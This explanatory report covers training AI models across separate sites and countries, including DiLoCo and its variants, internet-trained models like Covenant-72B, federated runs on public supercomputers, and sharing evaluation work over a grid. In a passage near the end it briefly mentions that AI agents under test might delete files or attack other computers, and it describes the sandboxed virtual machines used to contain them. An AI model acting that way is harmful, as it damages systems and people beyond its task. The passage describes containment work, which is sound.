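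The team also gave each worker a different kind of text, and the final model was about as good as when every worker had a random mixture. That would help countries that want to train on their own collections, although the largest model in these tests had only 400 million parameters.

### The two-site example with fewer exchanges

Two sites with about 2,000 GPUs each, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over a 100 Gbps link, need 107 seconds to exchange one full set of gradients. If they do this at every step, the transfers take about 290 days. With H = 100:

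235,000 steps ÷ 100 = 2,350 exchanges

2,350 exchanges × 107 seconds = about 251,000 seconds, or 2.9 days

The computing takes another 27 days at 10 seconds a step, so the two sites would finish in about 30 days, while one site alone would need 54. The second cluster is now worth having, provided DiLoCo needs no more steps than ordinary training to reach the same quality.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training a model of this size with 20-second steps. To spend 95 per cent of the time computing, sites would need a link of about 690 Gbps with ordinary training, 72 Gbps with H = 100 and 28 Gbps with H = 300.

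More powerful clusters make the problem harder again. With 20,000 GPUs at each site, a step takes about one second, so the sites would compute for 100 seconds and then wait 107 seconds for the exchange. They would need a faster link, a larger H or smaller updates.

### Making each update smaller

Developers can shrink an update by quantising it, which means sending each number with fewer bits. They have used 8 bits and 4 bits in place of the usual 16 or 32. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the transfer to a quarter but introduces rounding errors.

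Sparsifying an update means sending only its largest numbers. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined sparsifying with quantising in a method called SparseLoCo. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096, and from each block a site sends only the 64 largest changes. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, so:

64 changes × 14 bits ÷ 4,096 weights = 0.22 bits per weight

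That is 146 times less than sending every change at 32 bits. The site stores the changes it doesn't send and adds 95 per cent of that store to its next update before it picks the 64 largest changes again. A small change that keeps recurring therefore builds up until it is large enough to send.

The savings multiply when developers combine these methods. For the two-site example over 100 Gbps:

| Method | Each site sends per exchange | Time per exchange | Total transfer time |
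|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step, 16 bits | 1,342 GB | 107 seconds | 290 days |
| H = 100, 16 bits | 1,342 GB | 107 seconds | 2.9 days |
| H = 100, 4 bits | 336 GB | 27 seconds | 17.5 hours |
| H = 30, SparseLoCo | 18 GB | 1.5 seconds | 3.2 hours |

Sparse updates are harder to combine because each site picks different weights to send. In SparseLoCo, every participant downloads everyone else's update and does the averaging itself, so each download grows with the number of participants. This makes no difference with two sites, but with a thousand, each would download about 18 terabytes per round to train a model of this size.

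Compression also discards information. Epoch AI judges the loss in quality modest, but notes that developers have not tried many of these methods at large scale or in combination.

### Exchanging while training continues

Sites using plain DiLoCo send nothing for a long time, then send everything at once and wait. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different steps. The total traffic stays the same, but it is spread evenly over time, and the sites keep computing while a fragment is in transit. With 100 fragments and H = 100, each site in the two-site example would send about 13 gigabytes during each 10-second step, which an 11 Gbps link could carry without making the sites wait.

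The drawback is that a site trains on slightly old values because the averaged ones arrive a step or two late. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that short delays hardly affect quality.

An ocean between sites is then much less of an obstacle. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter run needed the full capacity of the MAREA cable for almost 6 seconds per exchange. At H = 100, the sites would compute for 480 seconds between exchanges, so a twentieth of that capacity would be enough if they sent the data in the background.

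Streaming still requires all the sites to reach the same step together, so slow or broken machines remain a problem. Decoupled DiLoCo, which a Google team published in April 2026, removes that requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace. A central program, the syncer, collects a fragment from whichever learners are ready. It waits for a minimum number of them, gives others a short grace period, and gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. If a learner fails, the syncer leaves it out. After a long failure, the learner can rejoin by copying the current state from another learner.

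Decoupled DiLoCo was used to train a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with eight learners, while simulating the failures that 1.2 million chips would have if each failed once a year. It spent 88 per cent of the available time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary data-parallel training, even though the latter could drop failed chips and continue. The finished models performed about equally well under the same failures. Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 69.7 for ordinary training, and 58.6 against 59.4 on tests with images. It needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In other runs, it matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

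Countries that pool their clusters will probably have different chips, and the Google team tested that too. It trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's own chips, with the slowest learners at least 18 per cent behind the fastest:

| What the syncer did | Time spent on useful work | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
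| Went ahead as soon as one was ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Went ahead after one, plus a grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Never waiting kept every chip busy but produced a clearly worse model. A grace period of up to one step recovered nearly all the lost quality.

Decoupled DiLoCo can also use machines that are free for only part of a run. In one test, the number of learners rose from four to eight whenever extra chips were available, and training took 75 per cent of the original time. Ordinary training gained nothing from the extra chips because it lost too much time to reorganising and slow exchanges. Supercomputer centres that can offer the LHC experiments only short bursts of time could therefore contribute to a training run. But the syncer holds the shared weights, so the partners would have to agree on who runs it.

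### What each extra site costs in quality

With more sites, more copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Charles and colleagues measured the effect by training models of different sizes with one, two, four and eight copies. They kept H at 30 and used the same total amount of data for all models of the same size. The table shows how the loss, a measure of prediction error, differed from that of ordinary training.

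| Model size | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

A single copy does better than ordinary training because the outer step with momentum helps even without other copies. The penalty for extra copies shrinks as models grow, and with two copies it disappears by 2.4 billion parameters.

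A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in computing. Epoch AI interprets these results to mean that going from one copy of the model to eight raises the loss about as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. By that measure, eight equal clusters provide the effective computing of about five.

The penalty may be smaller for large models. In the team's formula for ordinary training, loss is inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.095. A 1.1 per cent higher loss is therefore equivalent to having about 11 per cent fewer parameters. Because the amount of data grows with the model, this corresponds to a 1.25-fold cut in computing. This figure is lower than Epoch AI's partly because it compares eight copies with ordinary training, while Epoch AI's baseline is a single DiLoCo copy, which performs slightly better than ordinary training.

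These numbers don't support confident predictions about much larger models, because the largest model tested had 10 billion parameters, a 67th of DeepSeek-V3's total, and the team didn't test eight copies at that size. The trend does favour large models, though. So does the team's finding that DiLoCo works well with larger batches than ordinary training does, which lets a run use more GPUs at once and take fewer steps.

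### Why a few large clusters are the better case

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods. A large company can train across several of its own clusters, or a community of volunteers can train a model over the internet. A group of countries with one big machine each would resemble the company much more than the volunteers.

Quality is one reason. Epoch AI extrapolates the 1.5-fold penalty to 10,000 machines and gets a sixfold penalty, which means they would do the work of about 1,700. It calls this estimate naive, and an early result suggests it may be too optimistic. When Douillard and colleagues increased the number of workers from 8 to 64 and kept the steps per worker the same, they used eight times as much computing, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. Their model was very small, and a larger one could probably have made better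 use of that much data.

Memory is a more basic limit, because every DiLoCo site must hold the whole model and its working data, which take up at least 5 terabytes for DeepSeek-V3. A national cluster can spread that over hundreds of GPUs in one building, but a home computer can't hold it.

Pluralis Research, which works on training over the internet, avoids this problem with pipeline parallelism and compresses the activations sent between machines by up to a hundredfold. It has trained models of about 8 billion parameters this way. The approach suits larger models better, because communication grows in proportion to a model's width while computation grows with the square of the width.

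Link speeds also differ greatly. Sending one uncompressed update for DeepSeek-V3 would take two days over a 60 Mbps home connection, but less than two minutes over a 100 Gbps link.

Companies already train single models across several sites, as countries would need to. According to *multicluster training*, Google trained its Gemini model on groups of 4,096 chips at several sites. Each group had a full copy of the model, and only data-parallel traffic passed between groups. In an NVIDIA test, training across two data centres 1,000 km apart ran at over 96 per cent of the single-centre speed. Partners with comparable links may not need DiLoCo.

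### The largest runs over the internet

INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect reported on in December 2024, was one of the first large tests of these methods. The model had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 machines with eight GPUs each. The machines exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps (H = 100). They computed for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took about 8 minutes, so they spent 82 per cent of the time computing.

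The finished model was weak. Lidin and colleagues found that it scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing would score 25. Epoch AI found it about as capable as another model trained with a similar amount of computing at around the same time, so the low score seems to come mainly from the small scale of the run.

Nous Research trained Consilience, a larger model with 40 billion parameters, over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens, but it did worse, scoring 24.2 per cent after its first run, no better than guessing. Nous Research used a different method, which exchanges compressed updates at every step.

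Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, was much more successful. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs could join, and at least 70 participants did at some point, though no more than 20 could contribute to any one round. Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so they spent about 94.5 per cent of the time computing.

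The table compares it with two models that other developers trained in single data centres.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |

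These results show that a model trained over the internet can match a conventionally trained one of the same size, although Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023. They don't isolate the effect of distance, because the three developers used different data and settings.

The run needed faster connections than its description suggests. Lidin and colleagues give the limits as 500 "Mb/s" for downloads and 110 for uploads, and "Mb" normally means megabits. But a compressed update for 72 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload at 110 megabits per second, twice as long as the whole exchange took. The figures make more sense as megabytes per second, because an upload would then take about 18 seconds and downloading the other participants' updates about a minute. Each participant would then have needed about 4 Gbps, which a university can get more easily than a household.

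Since the organisers didn't know the participants, they had to check the work. Their software applied a participant's update to the model and measured whether predictions improved on a small sample of text. It also tested whether the update helped more with the participant's assigned data than with other data, which made it harder to copy someone else's work. On average, 24 participants submitted updates each round, and the software accepted about 17.

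An international project would know its partners, but it could use the same test to identify which site had faulty hardware without giving investigators access to every country's machines.

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B joined many small groups of GPUs, whereas two countries would probably link two large clusters. If they trained a model of 32 billion parameters on clusters 9,000 miles apart, over a 25 Gbps link, each site would need about 20 seconds to send a full update at two bytes per weight. The distance would add little, since a signal would travel that far through fibre in about 0.07 seconds.

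### How far these runs are from the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest models overall, such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that the computing used for internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that they would, because it would be hard to gather enough chips through volunteer networks.

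Covenant-72B, published three months later, supports that doubt. A common estimate of the computing in a training run is six operations per parameter per token, which gives:

INTELLECT-1: 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²² operations

Covenant-72B: 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion = 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is an eightfold increase in the 15 months between the two reports, or about fivefold a year. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but at that rate training over the internet only keeps pace with the frontier. If the compute used to train frontier models has kept growing fivefold a year since Epoch AI's estimate, the largest now use about 5,000 times as much as Covenant-72B did.

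If internet training did catch up, rules that depend on finding large data centres would cover less of AI development.

Clark points out in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B used about 160 GPUs at a time, while frontier models train on tens or hundreds of thousands. For governments, this gap is mostly a matter of money. Countries that bought a few thousand GPUs each would start with far more computing power than any of these volunteer networks. But they would be using DiLoCo at a scale well beyond the published tests of its quality, so they would be wise to compare it with ordinary training on a smaller model first.

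## Trials of one training run across public supercomputers

Companies that train one model at several sites decide when their own machines run, but users of a public supercomputer can't. A researcher submits a job, the job waits in a queue, and the centre stops it when it reaches a time limit. In October 2026, researchers at SURF, which runs the Dutch national supercomputer, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee reported a training run that worked under these conditions on three machines. The model was clearly worse than one trained on a single machine, and adding a second site slowed training.

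### One small model on three machines

In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier at Oak Ridge. The sites are up to 7,400 km apart. Snellius has NVIDIA chips, while LUMI and Frontier have AMD chips, which need different software.

The sites used DiLoCo and exchanged updates every 100 steps (H = 100). A coordinator, a program on a separate machine, applied the outer step, which the team adapted so that sites could come and go:

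- The coordinator weights each site's changes by the number of tokens it processed. In the two-site run, LUMI handled 64 pieces of text per step and Snellius 32, so LUMI's changes counted twice as much.
- If only one site is running, the coordinator applies its changes in full. The usual outer step size of 0.7 would throw away part of that site's work.
- Every update carries the number of the round it started from, and the coordinator rejects outdated ones. A job that restarts with old weights therefore can't spoil the model.
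- A site that joins late copies the current model and picks up the training schedule where the others are.

Frontier's processors can connect to outside systems only through a web proxy that cuts off long connections, so the team wrote a second version of the exchange that uses only short web requests.

### Leasing blocks of text

Every site had the same copy of the training text, so the system had to prevent two sites from training on the same passages. Giving each site a fixed third would have failed, because the sites ran at different speeds and nobody knew when each would be available. The coordinator instead leases out small blocks:

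1. It shuffles the blocks into a random order that all sites can reproduce.
2. A site leases enough blocks for its next 100 steps.
3. While the site trains, it sends regular signals that keep the lease alive.
4. The site saves its weights and then reports the blocks as finished. If it crashes before saving, the coordinator still counts those blocks as unfinished.
5. If the signals stop, the lease expires and the coordinator offers the blocks to other sites.

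During a 23.8-hour run, the coordinator leased 2,070 blocks of about two million tokens each. Sites left the run four times, and 25 blocks (1.2 per cent) went back into the pool. The sites completed the other 2,045, with none lost or counted twice. When Frontier's first job failed while holding nine blocks, LUMI took over five and Frontier's restarted job took four.

Frontier completed 1,181 blocks, LUMI 649 and Snellius 215. If each machine had been assigned a fixed third of the blocks, Snellius would have finished only 32 per cent of its share by the time the run ended.

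### Quality and speed

The team measured quality by perplexity on text kept out of training. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token, so a score of 28 is like choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. All the runs in the table lasted 20,000 steps.

| Run | Perplexity | Time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snellius alone | 28.2 | 5 h 41 min | 192,000 |
| One site, higher learning rate | 24.5 | – | – |
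| LUMI and Snellius | 37.5 | 19 h 48 min | 55,000 |
| Frontier, LUMI and Snellius | 34.7 | – | – |

In the three-site run, LUMI and Frontier trained together and then dropped out, and Snellius continued alone. The run's better score doesn't show that a third site helps, because part of the run was ordinary single-site training, which probably explains the improvement.

The two-site run was slower than training on Snellius alone. It had 200 rounds of 100 steps, and each round took about 356 seconds. Snellius alone took about 102 seconds for 100 steps, including LUMI's share of the work. The team timed the exchange separately and found that sending weights and saving checkpoints took about 112 seconds per round, longer than Snellius alone needed for all of a round's training.

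The faster site probably spent much of the remaining time waiting for the slower one. In one unbalanced test, it sat idle for 75 per cent of the training phase. Giving it more text per step cut its idle time to 8 per cent.

Distance accounted for little of the time spent exchanging weights. One copy of the weights is about 1.4 gigabytes, which a 100 Gbps link could carry in about a tenth of a second, but communication took about 95 seconds. Some of that delay came from software that packed the model into 310 separate pieces. Sending it as a single file saved 14 seconds per round.

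The overhead hardly changes with the number of local steps, so exchanging less often makes it a smaller part of the total:

| H | Training per round | Overhead per round | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 236 seconds | 112 seconds | 32.2% |
| 1,000 | 1,774 seconds | 107 seconds | 5.7% |
| 2,000 | 3,602 seconds | 116 seconds | 3.1% |

Both participants in this test were on LUMI, so the figures don't include an exchange with Frontier. The quality results come from runs with H = 100. A project can't assume it would get both 5.7 per cent overhead and a perplexity of 34.7, because the copies drift further apart when they exchange less often.

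### Why quality fell

A rise in perplexity from 28.2 to 37.5 means the loss was about 8.5 per cent higher. Charles and colleagues at Google found a penalty of only 0.2 per cent for two copies of a 550-million-parameter model. The difference has several possible explanations, and the SURF experiment did very little to test them directly.

Model size probably matters, since DiLoCo's penalty shrinks as models grow. But Google's smaller model, nearly the same size as SURF's, did far better. So did a 561-million-parameter model trained at sites with identical NVIDIA chips, reported in *Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows* (Wiesner, Becker and colleagues, 2026). Its perplexity on the training text was 14.8 with one site, 15.5 with two, and 15.1 when sites joined and left according to the supply of surplus renewable power. The difference in loss between one site and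 two was under 2 per cent. Adding the second site also cut training time from 17.8 hours to 11.1. These projects differ in data and settings, so the comparison is only indirect evidence that small size isn't the main cause.

Palanciyan and colleagues attribute their result to how they matched the runs, with the sites together taking the same number of steps, and using the same total batch, as the single machine. *Photon* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024) had reported that models of up to 7 billion parameters performed better with federated training than with ordinary training. According to the SURF team, *Photon*'s federated set-up took about eight times as many steps on the same amount of text, with smaller batches and higher learning rates. This is a plausible reason for the disagreement, but the SURF team didn't rerun its own experiment with more steps to check.

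Tuning is the only factor tested directly, and only for the single-site run. Raising the learning rate there cut perplexity from 28.2 to 24.5, so the rate shared by all the main runs was too low for one site. The two-site run might also improve with a better rate, or with outer-step settings other than those the team took from the original DiLoCo paper. But better tuning of both runs wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap between them, which is wider against the best single-site result than in the headline figures.

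The effect of mixing hardware is also unknown. Google lost little quality when it combined two generations of its own chips, but NVIDIA and AMD machines differ more from each other. Running both copies on Snellius would have separated the effect of the hardware from the effect of DiLoCo. The run was short as well, with between six and seven tokens per parameter, compared with about 23 in the renewable-power test. One guess is that the copies needed more training to recover from their early differences.

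### Predicting the queues

No queueing system starts jobs at several independent centres together, so the SURF team wrote a planner that estimates when each machine will be free. All three centres use the same queueing software, Slurm, which lets any user get an estimated start time for a job without submitting it. These estimates tend to be too late because they allow every job ahead in the queue its full requested time. The planner corrects them using records of how long jobs actually ran. It then assigns work to each site according to its expected start, its speed and its time limit, which ranges from 24 hours on Frontier to 120 on Snellius.

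The team calculated how this would work for a run of 100 billion tokens on LUMI and Snellius. If both were free, they would finish in about 27 hours. If one was busy for the first 40 hours, waiting for it before starting would bring the total to about 67 hours. The planner would do better:

- With Snellius busy, LUMI would start alone and the run would take about 55 hours, a saving of 18 per cent.
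- With LUMI busy, Snellius would finish the whole run in 38 hours, before LUMI was free. That saves 43 per cent.

The larger saving comes from not using the second machine at all. Both figures are calculations that assume no site waits for another during an exchange, which was far from true in the two-site run.

### American laboratories with data that can't move

The US Department of Energy's laboratories have run larger trials, mainly for a different reason. They want to train on all their data while moving only the model, because some of the data are classified or proprietary and other datasets are too big to gather in one place. *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested this on four machines: Aurora and Polaris at Argonne near Chicago, Frontier at Oak Ridge, and Perlmutter in Berkeley.

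The team used 1,788 GPUs from three manufacturers to fine-tune Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 3.3 million chemistry exercises. Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a particular subject and needs far less computing than pre-training. The exercises were public, but the team imitated private collections by giving each supercomputer different kinds of exercises. For example, Aurora had exercises on chemical reactions and Perlmutter had exercises on the names of molecules.

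The loss on test questions fell from 1.39 to 0.37 in eight rounds of about 40 minutes each. The combined model did better on the full range of questions than any one site's model, which shows that it learned from more than one site's data. The team didn't train a comparison model on all the data in one place, so it's unknown how much quality, if any, was lost by splitting the training across sites.

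Three nuclear-security laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, built a separate prototype called Chandler, described in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025). A program at each laboratory submits jobs to the local queue and exchanges model weights with a central server through encrypted tunnels, while the data stay on site.

For a public test, the laboratories continued the pre-training of Llama 3 models on two billion tokens of recent scientific papers, with a third at each site. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, gives the times:

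| Model | All the text at one site | One site's third | Three sites together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion | 38 hours | 12 hours | In progress |

The 70-billion-parameter model's single-site run was shorter than the 8-billion-parameter model's because it used many more chips. Three sites trained the two smaller models 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as one site did. Some of the lost time was spent in queues. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the laboratories have since moved the system to larger classified machines and trained models on proprietary data.

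### Queues, memory and approvals

For the four-machine run, the Argonne team avoided the queues by asking each centre to reserve 64 nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer, for the same period. Arranging this with the operators took so much work that the team calls it "a process that does not scale". Queueing was worse for jobs of that size, since those using 64 nodes or more on Polaris had waited a median of over 100 hours for 40-minute rounds of training.

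Small jobs start sooner, so the queues can be part of the training method. Li, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *FedQueue*, set a fixed length for each round and gave each site an amount of training that should fit:

training time = round length − predicted wait − safety margin

With two nodes per machine, the median wait was about 17 minutes on Aurora and 8 on Polaris. A 40-minute round with a two-minute margin would therefore leave 21 minutes for training on Aurora and 30 on Polaris. FedQueue updates its predictions after every job. If a site misses the deadline, the others continue without it, and the late update is included in the next round at two-thirds of the normal weight.

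On the same four machines and the same chemistry exercises, FedQueue reached a loss of 0.37 in under five hours. A method that waited for every site reached 0.45, and the best earlier method reached 0.43. Of 44 updates, 32 arrived on time and the other 12 were at most one round late. Kotevska and colleagues also report that FedQueue reached its target 60 per cent faster, but that figure comes from simulated queues and a small model that recognises handwritten digits. FedQueue can't yet distinguish a failed job from a late one. Its predictions were typically off by a minute or two, and would be much harder to make for large jobs that wait for days.

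Memory was the first obstacle for the nuclear-security laboratories. Each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 130 gigabytes, and the machine that combines the updates may have to hold several copies. The laboratories ran the software that combines updates on login nodes, the small shared computers where users submit jobs. They and the software's developers solved the problem by compressing messages and streaming weights from files. Carlson no longer considers memory a bottleneck.

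Reliability is harder because the software requires the server and the sites to stay in constant contact, even though they have little to do during training. A lost connection can end the run. The laboratories want software that tolerates longer gaps in contact and saves the state of the whole federation, so that they can resume a run after a failure.

The laboratories also needed permission to share weights, because a model can reveal parts of its training data. Their computing executives put the rules for data and weight transfers into a single memorandum of understanding. At the four science machines, researchers had to set up access separately with each centre's credentials, and some centres don't accept another institution's credentials for starting jobs or transfers. Kotevska and colleagues found that agreements and approvals often determine how long a federated project takes. Their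 evidence comes mostly from laboratories under one government department, with similar security rules, so partners in different countries would probably need longer.

### European awards and plans

Europe has planned much larger models, but its awards of computing time have not yet produced a published model trained across its supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models* lists an award of 600,000 node-hours on Italy's Leonardo, starting in August 2025, to train a 27-billion-parameter model. EuroHPC JU's *Joint Proof of Concept* lists another 800,000 on LUMI, starting in November 2025, for a 32-billion-parameter model. LUMI has four GPUs per node, so its award comes to 3.2 million GPU-hours. This is more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, although LUMI's chips are slower.

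Each award lasted three months and covered time on only one supercomputer. The project summaries are plans and contain no measurements, although they say the training "proves" the method works at scale.

A University of Turin project, xFFL, is more relevant because it aims to combine the power of several supercomputers for pre-training. It had an allocation of 32,000 node-hours on Barcelona's MareNostrum 5 until November 2025. EuroHPC JU's *Cross-Facility Federated Learning* mentions completed smaller experiments but gives no results for the large run.

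The Boom project has got further. It plans to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens at three or more European institutions. *BOOM* (Ciccone, 2025) reports that the team had trained the model on 2.5 trillion tokens in 21 days with 400 GPUs, all on MareNostrum 5. They had also tested DiLoCo by restarting from a checkpoint and splitting the batch between several copies of the model. The paper lists training across several supercomputers as a next step. *LLMs pretraining* (Mom, 2025) describes a plan to release a small model first and use it to attract computing time for a big one.

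Boom's first stage used about 200,000 of the 250,000 GPU-hours in the team's grant. At the same speed, the remaining 8.5 trillion tokens would take about 685,000 more GPU-hours. The team also has to work around job limits of 24 to 72 hours, frequent maintenance and processors with no internet connection. Ciccone saw no remedy for the lack of internet access except negotiating with the centres.

### What the grid already has, and what it lacks

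The LHC grid already does several jobs for which these teams built or adapted their own tools:

| Task | In the training trials | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Assign work and recover it after a crash | SURF's leasing system | PanDA and its pilots |
| Move large files between sites | Direct exchange, or a separate transfer service | Rucio and FTS |
| Supply the right software | Separate set-ups for each machine | CVMFS and containers |
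| Identify users | Each centre's own credentials | Certificates and tokens that all sites accept |
| Agree on common rules | A memorandum between three laboratories | WLCG's memorandum and security policies |

An AI federation could save years by borrowing from the right-hand column, especially the arrangements for trust. Like the LHC experiments, it would still have to persuade supercomputer centres to accept those arrangements.

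The grid can't start jobs at several sites at the same time. Independent jobs never need this, so neither the grid's software nor its pledges provide for it. A country can deliver everything it has pledged for the year and still have no processors free when a partner's job begins. If Frontier starts a 24-hour job on Monday morning and LUMI's job starts on Tuesday afternoon, the first job ends before the second begins.

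The grid's pilot jobs could hold processors at each site until all the partners were ready, but processors secured early would sit idle. In the four-machine American run, a one-hour wait for Polaris would have wasted more than 1,500 GPU-hours at the other three centres. SURF's method avoids this waste by letting the available sites carry on without the others. But a run that needs the combined power of several machines to finish on time still needs them to be available together for most of the run.

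Countries that buy machines for a joint project can coordinate schedules more easily than researchers who borrow time on existing ones. They can reserve the same weeks at every site and schedule maintenance together. But each owner would have to give up control of its machine for those weeks, which no member of the LHC grid has had to do.

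## AI work that can be split among sites

Much AI work consists of jobs that don't depend on each other, so countries can share it without reserving their machines for the same weeks. How well a grid-like system could run each kind of work depends on what each site must receive, how often, and how much is lost when a job fails.

| Work | What a site must receive | How often | What it sends back | Cost of a lost job |
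|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Weights and test tasks | Once per model version | Answers and scores | One task |
| Synthetic data generation | Weights and prompts | Once per model | Text | One batch of prompts |
| Inference for researchers | Weights, then users' prompts | Weights once, prompts all day | Text | One answer |
| Reinforcement learning attempts | New weights, or the changes to them | Every training step, or every few | Attempts and scores | A few attempts |
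| Small training runs | Training text, often terabytes | Once per dataset | A finished model of a few gigabytes | Work since the last checkpoint |
| Interpretability | Weights and sample texts | Once per model | Findings, or terabytes of raw measurements | One batch of text |
| Single pre-training run across sites | Updates from all the other sites | Every step, or every few hundred | Its own updates | One site's recent work, and often delay for the rest |

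Palanciyan and colleagues point out that running more steps between exchanges in a run like SURF's reduces traffic but loses more work when a site drops out. Independent jobs don't have this trade-off.

Interpretability researchers study how a model arrives at its output, often by recording its activations, the numbers each layer produces. If a layer produces 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, recording one layer over a billion tokens gives 16 terabytes, which a 100 Gbps link can carry in 21 minutes. Recording 60 layers gives nearly a petabyte, which takes 21 hours. Researchers would do better to send their programs to the site that has the activations, as physicists do with collision data.

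### Ten thousand tasks at ten sites

Suppose a public institute wants to test a model on 10,000 tasks, such as repairing faulty software, and gives 1,000 to each of ten sites. The weights take up one terabyte, as they would for a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each. Over a 100 Gbps link, one copy takes:

1,000 gigabytes × 8 ÷ 100 Gbps = 80 seconds

If all ten sites download from the same 100 Gbps connection, they need about 13 minutes. Say each task takes half an hour and each site can run 50 at once. The ten sites then finish 10,000 tasks in 10 hours, while one site would need 100 hours. If each task produces a one-megabyte record, the results total 10 gigabytes, which the same link could carry in under a second.

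Network speed hardly matters for the evaluation because each site downloads the weights only once. Even a 1 Gbps link would be enough, since the download would take a little over two hours. Two sites pre-training a model of this size in the ordinary way would have to send as much data at every step.

A site failure also delays the work only slightly. If one site goes offline after five hours, the institute already has the results of 500 of that site's tasks, and the other nine sites can take over the rest. The evaluation then takes about 11 hours instead of 10.

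Each site also has to load the model's weights from storage into its GPUs, so it makes sense to send tasks in large batches. *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025) describes an inference service at Argonne that runs each batch as its own job and loads the model once per batch. Users had submitted 4.6 million requests in 49 batches, an average of about 94,000 per batch.

### Memory, isolation and comparable results

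The main technical obstacle is memory. A site needs enough fast GPU memory to hold the whole model and the text it is processing. Tanikanti and colleagues put this at about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters and 800 gigabytes or more for one with 405 billion. The Czech national inference service has invited other institutions to connect their machines, but it requires at least four recent GPUs with a total of 500 gigabytes of memory (e-INFRA CZ, *National LLM service hosted at CERIT-SC crosses 100 billion processed tokens milestone*). Four common 80-gigabyte NVIDIA H100s have only 320 gigabytes. Many grid sites bought ordinary processors for physics and couldn't take part.

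Small sites could each hold a few layers of a model and pass activations along. Prime Intellect did this in SYNTHETIC-2, a project that used volunteers' machines to generate synthetic data (text written by a model for use in training), and released four million worked solutions in July 2025. Splitting a model this way slows each answer, because every token has to pass through all the sites before the next can start. If the transfers add 20 milliseconds per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 200 seconds longer. In bulk generation the machines can work on other answers in the meantime, but a researcher using the model interactively would notice the delay.

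Tests of agents, models that act by running commands or using other software, also need isolated environments, because an agent might delete files or attack another computer, by mistake or otherwise. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, did this when training its own model. Each attempt gets its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with a complete development environment, and a separate service filters its internet traffic. Each cluster can start more than 500 of these virtual machines a second.

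Public supercomputers are a long way from offering this. On the three Finnish machines that ran LHC jobs, one container could not start another, and a centre with that restriction is unlikely to let outsiders start thousands of virtual machines. But the environments can run at a different site from the model, because little more than commands and their output has to pass between them. Cursor, for example, used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Grid sites without GPUs could therefore run the environments for a model hosted elsewhere, which would give countries without an AI cluster a useful part in evaluation.

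Comparable results across sites are harder to guarantee. One site may store the weights at lower precision to save memory, as the Czech service does with one of its models, and different chips round numbers differently. A tiny difference can change one token and then everything the model writes after it. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different expert. Because of this problem, Cursor's inference software records which experts it used so that the training software can use the same ones.

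Evaluators can reduce these differences by using the same numerical precision and software at every site. They should limit tokens rather than time, because a slower chip does less work in an hour. Assigning tasks to sites at random also helps, so that no site gets all the hard ones. Running a shared subset of tasks at every site would reveal only large faults, because if a model solves half of 100 shared tasks, chance alone will typically move a site's score by about 5 percentage points.

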